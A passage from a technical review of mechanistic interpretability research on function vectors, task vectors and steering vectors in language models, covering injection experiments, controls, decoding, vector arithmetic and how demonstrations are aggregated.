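| A longer text about looking x up in a dictionary | 46.0% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 81.1% | 97.8% |
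| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7% | 44.2% | 57.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% |

Four of the five tasks score lowest on "When I think of x, I usually". This may be because the sentence needs a verb before the answer, which uses up some of the five tokens. For the word "sit", for example, GPT-J continues with "think of stand". This test is scored differently from the zero-shot test, so the past-tense vector's 67.2% in one sentence can't be compared directly with its 19.7% on bare queries.

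The sentence about synonyms is the hardest test of the antonym vector because its wording cues a synonym. With the vector inserted, GPT-J still gave an antonym in 52.7% of cases, such as "correct" for "erroneous", so the vector can override an explicit cue in the text.

Capital cities also appeared when Todd and colleagues let the model generate ten tokens. For the prompt "A couple of years ago I visited x, and", adding the vector raised the share of continuations with the right capital from 3.9% to 56.7%. When x was Belarus, GPT-J without the vector went on to describe Soviet-era typewriters, but with the vector it continued "and I was in Minsk". With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes kept writing in French after translating the first word, for example after rendering "knight" as "chevalier". Todd and colleagues infer that the vector captures more than single-word translation, although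 adding it again at every generated token probably contributes to this effect.

### Controls for an injection experiment

A rise in accuracy after injection could have causes other than a representation of the task. One is the disturbance itself. GPT-J tends to repeat a bare query, so anything that disrupts the repetition might let a better answer through. To test for this, researchers inject a random vector of the same length:

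r = ‖vₜ‖ · ε / ‖ε‖

where each coordinate of ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The layer, the scale and the scoring stay the same. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports such a control for a different kind of vector, which the study extracted from a language model and added to a model that also processes images. Across six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 66.6% without intervention, 66.4% with random vectors and 68.3% with the extracted ones. The size of the disturbance therefore does not explain the gain.

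However, a random vector is a weak control. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. Outperforming a random vector shows that the extracted vector's direction matters, but not that the vector represents a particular task. The extracted vector might only mark the prompt as a word puzzle, and the model might then supply the most likely relation.

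Swapping in another task's vector can show whether a vector does more than cue a type of answer, especially when the two tasks share their possible answers. Todd and colleagues extracted one vector for the next item in a sequence and another for the previous item. Given "Sunday", GPT-J answered "Monday" with the first vector and "Saturday" with the second. Given "December", it answered "January" and "November". Both tasks use the same days, months, letters and numbers as inputs and answers, so a general cue to name a day or a month could not produce this pattern. These are a few selected examples, but both vectors also raised accuracy well above the zero-shot baseline on the full datasets.

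A vector could also carry specific answers from the prompts that produced it. The dataset of countries and capitals has only 197 pairs, while 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a query, use 1,100. If researchers drew those prompts from the whole dataset, each country would appear five or six times on average. Testing the vector on queries whose answers did not appear in the extraction prompts rules out this leakage. Todd and colleagues score their vectors on a test set.

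*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports an example of this risk in GPT-2 small. Injecting the vector never produced the correct answer for the query. It did push the model towards the right category, such as capital cities, and gave capitals from the earlier prompts a small advantage, which was enough to make them the top prediction. A measure that accepted any capital would have counted this as success.

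The fourth safeguard is to report how researchers chose the layer and the scale. With 50 test queries and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. If researchers try many settings and report the best, they will tend to pick one that scored well on those queries partly by luck. They can avoid this by choosing the settings on separate development queries. For example, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* uses at most 50 queries per task to find the best layer. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* multiplies the vector by a factor α and searches over layers and values of α separately for each model. Unless researchers describe such a search, readers cannot tell whether a vector works across a broad range of settings or only at one.

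Even with all four controls, the mechanism remains uncertain. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that earlier work on steering included tests with random directions and off-target behaviour, but says these tests alone do not distinguish a fixed direction for a task from a change that depends on the input. Adding one constant vector may work even if the model normally computes something different for each query.

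### Later model families

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors much more widely than the original studies, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks involving antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation into and out of English. They inserted each vector at every layer and compared the model's zero-shot accuracy with its accuracy when given five demonstrations.

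Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors with default settings and with a wider search. The default kept the scale at 1 and used either 2 or 16 heads, or 2 or 64 in models above 14 billion parameters. The wider search also tried up to 1,024 heads and scales from 0.5 to 64, because a sum over a few heads can have a small norm compared with the residual stream. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that reached each fraction of five-demonstration accuracy.

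| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, wider search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, 53% of combinations recovered less than half of the accuracy that five demonstrations give. The wider search reduced this to 24%. That search covers 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, and Da Silva and colleagues report the best score that any of them achieved on the 50 test pairs. The search results are therefore optimistic, and a poor choice of settings is less likely to explain the remaining failures.

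The failures do not follow a simple pattern. Function vectors for translation out of English worked poorly in many models, especially Gemma 2 27B, and some models did not respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The vectors worked reasonably well in all seven, but failed on many tasks in Qwen2 7B. Models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, responded better to function vectors on average than their base versions, but worse to task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including the numbers of layers and heads and the type of attention, and found no clear explanation.

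Their results also weaken the claim that a few heads are enough. On the capital-cities task, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with only two of its 448 heads. On the same task, the vector had little effect in Mistral 7B v0.3 until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. A sum over half the model's heads may still specify the task, but it is not a compact summary drawn from a few heads.

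*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the same unevenness across 12 tasks, six models and eight templates. Naming a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", succeeded 90.2% of the time in a Gemma base model but 8.5% in a Llama base model. These figures are averages over the templates at the best layer and scale. The study had predicted that injection would fail on three spelling tasks, but it produced a word's first letter with 35.8% to 77.7% accuracy across all six models. Capitalising words worked in the Llama and Gemma models but hardly at all in the Mistral models. Only reversing a word matched the prediction, with accuracies between 2.8% and 39.3%.

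In each of the six models, injection worked better on tasks where the model already had higher zero-shot accuracy (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). *Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. This is plausible, but the correlations somewhat overstate the evidence because queries that a model answers correctly without the vector can also count towards its accuracy with the vector.

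A failed injection is hard to interpret. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports no success so far in inducing zero-shot performance in Gemma 3 models with function vectors. Those models may not gather the task into a vector of this kind, or the procedure may have picked the wrong heads, layer or scale. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind these methods are flawed. Their data refute the assumption that a standard procedure works across models, but the large improvement from the wider search suggests that many of the default failures were due to the procedure rather than the lack of a usable vector.

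### Contrastive steering vectors

Researchers use a similar operation to make a model more honest, more agreeable or more likely to refuse. In a common method, Contrastive Activation Addition, they run the model on matched examples with and without a behaviour and average the difference:

s = (1/N) · Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ⁺ is an answer that shows the behaviour, and yᵢ⁻ is an answer that does not. If the behaviour is honesty, xᵢ might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as yᵢ⁺ and "No" as yᵢ⁻. Adding s to the residual stream should then make honest answers more likely.

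The resulting vector differs from a function vector in several ways:

| | Function vector | Contrastive steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Few-shot prompts for one task | Examples with and without a behaviour |
| Contents | Average outputs of selected heads | Average difference in the whole residual stream |
| Intended effect | A different correct answer for each query | A shift in one tendency |
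| Usual measure | Whether the top token is correct | Change in the gap between two answers' logits |

The subtraction used to compute a contrastive vector removes whatever both sets of examples have in common, such as their layout. Computing a function vector involves no subtraction, so the vector keeps anything the selected heads add to every prompt. But the contrastive vector includes every difference between the two sets, whichever component produced it and whether or not it affects the behaviour.

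*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of contrastive vectors varied greatly between inputs, and that for some concepts incidental biases explained much of the variation. How well steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model. Many vectors still worked on new prompts, but for several concepts they failed after a reasonable change of wording.

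Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the same problem sample by sample in Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. The average effect was in the intended direction, but for about a third of the test samples the vector made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

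To explain the differences, Braun and colleagues compared the individual terms of the sum with the final vector. Where the differences h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) all pointed in roughly the same direction, steering was stronger and fewer samples moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better where the vector's direction cleanly separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Changing the prompts used to build a vector mattered less. Seven types of prompt gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 for the same behaviour, yet the vectors performed similarly. Since vectors pointing in quite different directions can have similar effects, a vector that steers well is not necessarily the model's own representation of the behaviour. Braun (2026) extends this work in a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and argues that steering is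 unreliable because adding a constant vector cannot approximate a behaviour that the model represents in a non-linear way.

Braun and colleagues expect their findings to hold for function vectors, but say this still needs testing. The usual accuracy scores would not show whether a function vector makes the correct answer less likely for some queries. If accuracy rises from 5.5% to 57.5%, the correct answer may have become more likely for some of the remaining 42.5% of queries without reaching first place, and less likely for others. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that average accuracy with a function vector fell below the zero-shot level in at most 1% of cases, but an average can improve while individual queries get worse. Measuring the change in the correct answer's probability for every query would show whether the findings hold.

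### What a successful injection establishes

When a vector passes the controls, injection shows that it can make that model perform the task, with later layers carrying out part of the computation. The model may also rely on other mechanisms when the prompt contains real demonstrations.

One reason is that the intervention can create a state that never occurs in ordinary use. In a few-shot run, each head adds its output once, at its own layer. An experimenter who multiplies the sum of these outputs by eight and adds it at a single layer may find a direction that triggers the task even though the heads never move the residual stream that far. Todd and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by adding the vector at its original size.

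Another reason is that the demonstrations may affect the answer by other routes. For instance, later heads could attend directly to a similar demonstration, and injecting the vector into a zero-shot prompt would not detect this because the prompt has no demonstrations. GPT-J's vector also fails to recover 42.5% of the answers the model gives with ten demonstrations. Some of these failures may occur because the vector is added at only one layer, but some may occur because the vector lacks information that the demonstrations supply.

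## What the vector encodes

The function vector for capital cities may specify the relation between a country and its capital. A simpler possibility is that it makes the names of all capitals more likely, and the country in the prompt determines which one the model outputs. These possibilities are hard to tell apart for capitals but easier for antonyms. Nearly any word is the opposite of some other word, so there is no short list of answers for the vector to promote.

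### Decoding the vector into words

Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-J's function vectors. These are the highest-scoring tokens for some of the tasks:

| Task | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered |
| Athlete to sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis |
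| Country to currency | Japanese, Chinese, Arabic, Russian, American |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Synonyms | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster |
| English to French | "masc", "embr", "è" and two stray symbols |

For most tasks the top tokens are possible answers, or at least the right kind of word. The antonym list instead contains words that suggest reversal in general, few of which would answer a typical query. The French list is nonsense, though "masc" might be the dictionary abbreviation for a masculine noun.

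Even when a vector's top tokens make sense, they do not identify the task. The vectors for matching landmarks to countries and national parks to countries share four of their top five tokens because the answers to both tasks are countries. The French and Spanish vectors also share four, ignoring spaces, yet injecting one makes GPT-J write French and injecting the other makes it write Spanish. The difference between them must lie further down the list or outside what the logit lens can show.

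### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If the decoded words were all that mattered, any other vector that decodes to the same words should work equally well. Todd and colleagues tested this by building such vectors. They decoded a function vector vₜ into a probability distribution over GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, kept only the k most probable tokens, and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities:

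v̂ = argmin over v of CE(Qₜₖ, D(v))

Here D is the model's decoder, Qₜₖ is the distribution over the top k tokens, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions agree. They then injected v̂ into zero-shot prompts in place of the original vector. The optimisation matched its targets closely, so a failure to reproduce the most probable words cannot explain poor accuracy.

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
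|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For four of the six tasks, matching the top 100 tokens gives an accuracy of about 5%, close to GPT-J's average without any vector, so these vectors don't work simply by making their most prominent decoded words more likely. The main exception is the capitals task, where making 100 tokens that are mostly capital cities more likely may be enough, since the country in the prompt then determines the answer.

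Capitals are also the only task on which matching more tokens made the result worse, though the difference is uncertain because accuracy varied a lot between random seeds (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points). The drop may occur because the 100-token version has to put nearly all the probability on those tokens, which requires pushing the output towards capitals more strongly than the original vector does.

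Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains necessary information beyond its top decoded words, and the 100-token results support this. The full-vocabulary results cannot support the stronger claim that the vector contains information that decoding could never reveal. A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 coordinates, so 50,000 exact probabilities would nearly determine it. They would not determine its length, because the decoder normalises its input before computing scores. The reconstructions may perform worse than the original vector because they have the wrong length, or because cross-entropy puts very little weight on matching improbable tokens.

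The lower-ranked tokens can matter a lot. For translation into French, matching the whole decoded distribution recovers 42.0% accuracy, almost as much as the original vector, even though the top-ranked tokens are unreadable. The decoded distribution contains the information about the task, spread over thousands of small differences in probability.

### Which words injection promotes

Decoding a vector directly omits everything that the later layers do with it. Todd and colleagues therefore also measured how injection changes the model's output, using the change in each token's log probability:

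Δ(w) = log f(p | hₗ := hₗ + vₜ)[w] − log f(p)[w]

For the query "South Africa", the capital-cities vector raised the log probability of the first token of "Pretoria" the most, by 4.7. If the logarithm is natural, this multiplies the token's probability by about 110. London rose by 1.3, Moscow by 1.1 and Paris by 1.0, although these are among the top tokens decoded from the vector itself. For "Syria", Damascus rose by 4.9 and London by 2.2. With the antonym vector and the query "static", the tokens that gained most included "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", while "counterpart" and "lesser" barely changed.

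In these examples, the vector has a weak general effect on its task's answers and a much stronger effect that depends on the query. The stronger effect is less precise than the task's name suggests. For South Africa, the largest gains after Pretoria were for tokens that begin Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, and for Syria they included Raqqa and Aleppo. The vector seems to favour cities in the country, with the capital first. This effect is more specific than that of the injections in GPT-2 small, which pushed the model only towards the general category. But Todd and colleagues show just a few queries, and a large gain does not guarantee a correct answer. For example, the beginning of "loup" rose by 6.3 for "wolf", but GPT-J still answered incorrectly.

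### Why a fixed offset cannot produce antonyms

In older word-embedding models such as word2vec, the difference between the vectors for "Athens" and "Greece" is roughly equal to the difference between those for "Beijing" and "China", so Athens − Greece + China is close to Beijing. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) calls a relation a linear analogy if adding the same displacement vector takes the first word of each pair to the second. A function vector could simply be such a displacement, which the model adds to its representation of the query.

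Todd and colleagues argue that this is impossible for antonyms. Let w be the embedding of "big" and w′ the embedding of "small". If the displacement v works in both directions, then

w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w

If adding a vector v to the embedding of either of two words gives the embedding of the other, then adding v twice returns the original embedding w. This gives w + 2v = w, so v = 0 and the two words have the same embedding. Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction. Adding a "next day" displacement to Monday seven times should return to Monday, so 7v = 0. Yet the function vector for the next item handles such cycles, giving "a" after "z", for example.

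Real embeddings do not satisfy such equations exactly, and a displacement would only have to land closer to the right word than to any other. The argument still holds under this weaker requirement. To bring "big" closer to "small" than to itself, v must move it more than halfway to "small". The same v must also move "small" more than halfway to "big", and no single v can do both because the directions are opposite.

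A similar argument applies to the model's output scores. GPT-J tends to repeat a bare query. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores "big" at 5 and "small" at 3 after the prompt "big:", and the reverse after "small:". Leaving aside the final normalisation, a vector that acted only through the unembedding matrix would shift the difference between the two scores by the same amount on both prompts. But producing the antonym requires a shift of more than 2 towards "small" on the first prompt and more than 2 towards "big" on the second. The same shift can't do both, so the model must combine the vector with the query before the unembedding.

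However, this computation could be simple. Suppose the model represents "big" as (size, +1) and "small" as (size, −1), where the second coordinate is polarity. Multiplying polarity by −1 turns each word into the other, and doing so twice restores the original. This operation is linear in the query, but it is not a fixed displacement, because it subtracts 2 from the polarity of "big" and adds 2 to the polarity of "small". The argument about cycles therefore rules out a fixed displacement but does not show that the model runs a complex procedure.

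It also assumes that one vector works in both directions. GPT-J's score of 48.2% is not enough to show this, because a vector that only turned positive words into negative ones could score almost 50% on a balanced list of antonyms. But individual answers suggest that the vector does work both ways. In ordinary sentences, it changed GPT-J's output from "improvement" to "deterioration" and from "injure" to "heal".

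The argument does not apply to most other tasks. When the task is to name a country's capital, for example, the inputs are never capitals, so a fixed displacement could in principle take every country to its capital. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that such displacements exist in Llama 2 7B. They ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and saved the state at the word's last token. They checked, for example, whether Athens − Greece + China had "Beijing" as its nearest neighbour among the words in the task. With unmodified states, this arithmetic gave the right capital 47% of the time.

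Accuracy rose to 80% when they first multiplied every state by

L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over 80 heads that copy word meanings

This matrix extracts the information that those heads normally pass on and suppresses much of the rest, such as spelling. Accuracy on capitals matched the model's own accuracy with five demonstrations. For changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding", a similar matrix built from heads that copy exact tokens worked better.

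Feucht and colleagues also tried arithmetic on the tasks from Todd's group, and it failed on many of them. They suggest that some of these tasks map many inputs to one output, which a parallelogram of differences represents badly, and that others are too complex for the embedding space. They also did not expect arithmetic to work on opposites, because of the argument about cycles. That argument may not apply to their dataset of opposites, where the example pair is "likely" and "unlikely". If every pair goes from a plain word to its negation, one displacement could work for all of them.

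### Where in the model injection works

Todd and colleagues' third piece of evidence is how the vector's effect depends on the layer where they inject it. Across tasks and models, the effect was strongest in the early and middle layers, then dropped sharply to almost nothing. The drop came around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70B model. The largest models had both the strongest effects and the sharpest drop. For extractive tasks, such as picking the fruit from a list, the effect varied less across layers in GPT-J, but in Llama 2 70B it often fell steeply too.

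Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers non-linear computations in the middle layers, and that late injection fails because it comes too late to trigger them. If the vector directly raised the scores of certain words, a late injection should work as well as an early one, since the residual stream would carry it unchanged to the output. One of the ten heads in GPT-J's function vector is in layer 24 of 28, beyond the point where injection stops working. In an ordinary run, that head probably contributes to the answer more directly than the others.

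The failure in late layers could have other explanations. Todd and colleagues injected the vector at the same length in every layer, and a fixed length has less effect if the residual stream is larger in later layers. The meaning of a direction may also change between layers, so that a vector built mostly from middle-layer outputs no longer works near the end. The argument about cycles still rules out a fixed displacement for antonyms, but for tasks without cycles, these explanations make the late failure weaker evidence against one.

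Other vectors work in late layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) described them in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, a few months before the first papers on function vectors. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. When they decoded the residual stream at the last token after each layer, the top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The MLP output in layer 19 caused the switch.

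To see whether this output was specific to Poland, they saved it and used it to replace the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 of new runs. The new prompts gave no hint of the task and repeated a string such as "table mug free China", so the model would otherwise have predicted "China" again. The replacement made the correct capital the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5%, and one for the past tense in 7.8%. Even where the answer did not reach the top, it usually rose, and the correct city moved on average from about 10th to 3rd place. These success rates are modest, but each vector came from a single prompt. The capital-city vector also raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on questions without examples from 5.6% to 33.0%.

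These vectors behave like displacements between words. Subtracting the capitalisation vector turned capital letters into lower case, as expected if adding it moves a word in a fixed direction. Merullo and colleagues also found the switch from query to answer in one-way opposites such as "able" and "unable". On average, they found no sign of this switch in relations where several inputs share an answer or one input has several answers, such as a country's official language or the kind of animal an anaconda is. Word2vec-style arithmetic has trouble with the same relations.

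The method transferred only partly to GPT-J, working well for capitalisation but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. Merullo and colleagues note that the choice of layers often depends on the model, so GPT-J may solve these tasks differently, or the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layers.

They also found that the late MLPs matter mainly when the answer is not in the prompt. Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise a colour word, and by 17% when it only had to copy the word as written.

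A function vector and a late displacement could both contribute to the same answer. The attention heads might specify the relation in the middle layers, and a later MLP might then add the displacement that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". That would explain why the function vector has to arrive early. For antonyms, the MLP would have to add a different vector for each query.

### Adding and subtracting functions

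Todd and colleagues next tried arithmetic on the function vectors themselves. They started with tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy repeats the first item (Italy), First-Capital gives its capital (Rome), and Last-Copy repeats the last item (France). From these three vectors they built a fourth:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

The sum makes sense if each vector consists of one part that selects an item and another that says what to do with it. The right-hand side is then

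(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

and the model should answer "Paris". The table compares three accuracies for each model: with ten demonstrations, with a function vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task, and with the sum. The figures are percentages of all queries, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations / extracted / sum | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
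|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| First letter, capitalised | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Company that makes it | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |
| Capitalise the word | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
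| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| French translation | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |

In GPT-J, the sum does better than ten demonstrations on three tasks, most clearly on naming the capital of the last country (60% against 32%). It fails most clearly on translating the last word into French (6% against 45%).

Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because selecting a word and transforming it are separate components of a task, possibly with separate mechanisms. If so, the sum should perform about as well as the vector extracted directly. This holds in Llama 2 70B, where the two score within 4 points of each other on seven tasks and 8 points apart on the eighth. The tasks include antonyms, for which no word displacement could perform the transformation.

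The smaller models fit the explanation less well. For the capital of the last country, the sum scores 45 points higher than the extracted vector in GPT-J and 36 points lower in Llama 2 13B. The GPT-J result may reflect a poor extracted vector, since the model does poorly on the combined task even with demonstrations, and the simpler tasks may give cleaner vectors. The Llama 2 13B result is harder to explain, because the extracted vector works well there. Either the component vectors do not separate cleanly in that model, or the difference between First-Capital and First-Copy includes something specific to the first position.

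The French failures have more than one cause. In GPT-J and Llama 2 13B, the sum performs worse than an already poor extracted vector, so addition accounts for part of the failure. In Llama 2 70B, both vectors fail, at 17% and 13%, although the model reaches 84% with demonstrations. Separating selection from translation cannot help if even the directly extracted vector does not make the model do the task.

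The experiments also don't properly test this explanation, because every sum combines selecting a word by its position in a list with one operation on that word. If selection and transformation combine well because they are different kinds of step, then combining two transformations, such as finding an antonym and translating it into French, should work less well. If those sums also worked, the explanation would be too narrow.

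Addition is more plausible if tasks differ along a small number of directions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for such directions in Llama 3 8B, using prompts about factual relations. They ran the model on intact and corrupted prompts, then patched part of the residual stream from the intact run into the corrupted one. Patching a subspace with 68 to 73 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching the remaining dimensions restored none. Random subspaces of the same size restored little. When one relation's content in the subspace was replaced with another's, the model's answers shifted to the new relation.

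The information that distinguishes these relations therefore seems to occupy a small part of the residual stream. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the whole mechanism is this compact, and they cite evidence that patching a subspace can steer a model even if the model does not normally use that subspace. Their swaps replace one relation with another, which is a weaker test than combining two relations.

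### A proof for a simplified transformer

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that training can produce vector addition in a much simplified transformer, with softmax attention, normalisation and a residual connection. They model each task as a vector a and each word's particular meaning within that task as +b or −b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length one. In one of their examples the task is "national symbol", the query is "China" and the answer is "panda":

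query: x = 0.1a + b

answer: y = a + b

Adding the task vector to the query gives x + a = 1.1a + b, which points almost exactly towards the answer. If every word vector has length one, "panda" scores about 1.48 and "China" about 1.10, so the model outputs "panda".

According to the proof, whether gradient descent finds this solution depends on the training data. If the model trains on question-and-answer sentences, the attention output approaches a and the error can become arbitrarily small, even on few-shot prompts. If the model trains on the few-shot prompts themselves, the output also includes some of the b components, which belong to particular words. These interfere with the addition, so the error stays at a constant level, about 20% in a simulation.

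Bu and colleagues also consider combinations of tasks. When a prompt mixes two or three tasks, the attention output is approximately

Σ wₖ aₖ, with every wₖ > 0 and Σ wₖ = 1

The weights reflect how likely each task is given the prompt, which resembles the Bayesian average of Xie and colleagues. The trained model can also handle a new task whose vector is a non-negative combination of the task vectors it has learned.

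This result is too narrow to explain the success of Last-Capital. A weighted average represents uncertainty about which task the prompt shows, whereas Last-Capital requires two steps on the same input. The proof also does not cover negative weights, which Todd and colleagues use when they subtract First-Copy. Antonyms do not fit the theoretical model, because it represents opposite meanings as +*b* and −*b*, and adding *a* does not change the sign of *b*. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some factual-recall tasks with one-token answers.

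## How the demonstrations add up to the vector

The function vector heads read mostly from the demonstrations' outputs, such as "cold" in "hot: cold", so they can pick up the relation only if earlier layers have moved information about each input to its output. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of this in text classification, where the outputs are labels such as "Positive" and "Negative".

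Wang and colleagues stopped the label tokens from attending to any earlier text, five layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, doing this in the first five layers changed the predictions considerably. Doing it in the last five had little effect, as did isolating random non-label tokens. They also replaced the demonstrations with only the saved internal states of the labels and of layout words such as "Review:". GPT-J's average accuracy on four datasets fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, whereas supplying the same words as plain text gave 40.8%. The label tokens therefore gather information about the text before them. The study covered only classification, mostly with one demonstration per class.

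### Contextualization and aggregation

If each output collected information only from its own input, the model could process the demonstrations separately and combine them at the last token. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether such separate processing is enough in Gemma 2 2B. They treated attention from one position to another as a path they could cut. For example, to cut the path from "cold" to the final separator, they replaced the key and value vectors at "cold" with ones from a prompt of random words, but only for attention from the final separator. All other positions still used the original vectors.

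They first kept only the paths from each input to its own output, from the outputs to the last token, and from the query to the last token. They then restored selected paths between demonstrations, such as from one output to the next. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Whole model | No paths between demonstrations | Selected paths restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
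| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | none needed |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

Each figure comes from 100 test queries, so differences of a few points mean little. The large drops for capital cities and capitalisation show that processing the demonstrations separately is not enough for those tasks. Bakalova and colleagues chose which paths to restore based on accuracy in this model, which could inflate the figures in the last column. However, the same selections also recovered at least 90% of full accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. Without paths between demonstrations, the larger models did better on capital cities (78% and 80%) and worse on capitalisation (16% and 34%), so the need for these paths depends on the model as well as the task.

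Bakalova and colleagues call the exchange of information between demonstrations "contextualization" and the gathering of information at the last token "aggregation". Contextualization happens in the lower half of the model's 26 layers, and aggregation mostly in the middle and upper layers. The heads with the highest AIE mainly perform aggregation. The researchers selected ten heads separately for each of five tasks, and the same five heads, in layers 12 to 15, appear in every list.

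To find out what information each path carries, the researchers replaced its vectors with ones from altered prompts. On the paths from outputs to the last token, vectors from other correct pairs worked just as well, so the particular words don't matter. Vectors from mismatched pairs such as "France: London" made four of the five tasks fail, but when the task was to name an athlete's sport, accuracy stayed above 90% of its full level. For that task the prompt only has to contain athletes and sports, even if they are mismatched, which may be why Min and colleagues found that wrong labels do little harm on some tasks.

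The paths between demonstrations mostly carry information about the type of word. In the capital cities task, for example, accuracy fell when the replacement words were something other than countries or cities, but not when they were different countries or cities. In the capitalisation task with three demonstrations, these paths also carried some information about the relation.

Contextualization matters more when demonstrations are ambiguous. "Put" has the same form in the present and past tense, so "put: put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. When seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous in this way, Gemma 2 2B still gave the past tense 95% of the time. Without paths between demonstrations, accuracy fell to 56%, and most errors were copies of the query. Restoring a broad set of paths, including some through the separators, raised accuracy to 90%.

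Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the keys and values that the last token reads from the three informative demonstrations, such as "make: made". When the replacements came from prompts in which every demonstration was informative, accuracy dropped from 90% to 46%. Similar replacements for the ambiguous demonstrations did not lower accuracy. The representation of an informative demonstration must therefore change when ambiguous ones come before it, and the model relies on that change. Because the experiment replaced keys and values together, it cannot show whether the heads attend more to "made" or read different information from it.

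### Fitting a weighted sum

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, from the same group at Saarland University, separates these possibilities. The researchers begin by extracting a sub-vector for each demonstration. They mask attention so that the last token can read only demonstration i and the query, then add up the outputs of the function vector heads. The result is vᵢ. They fit the vector from the unmasked prompt as a weighted sum:

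v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The weights minimise the total squared error over a batch of prompts, plus a penalty on large weights:

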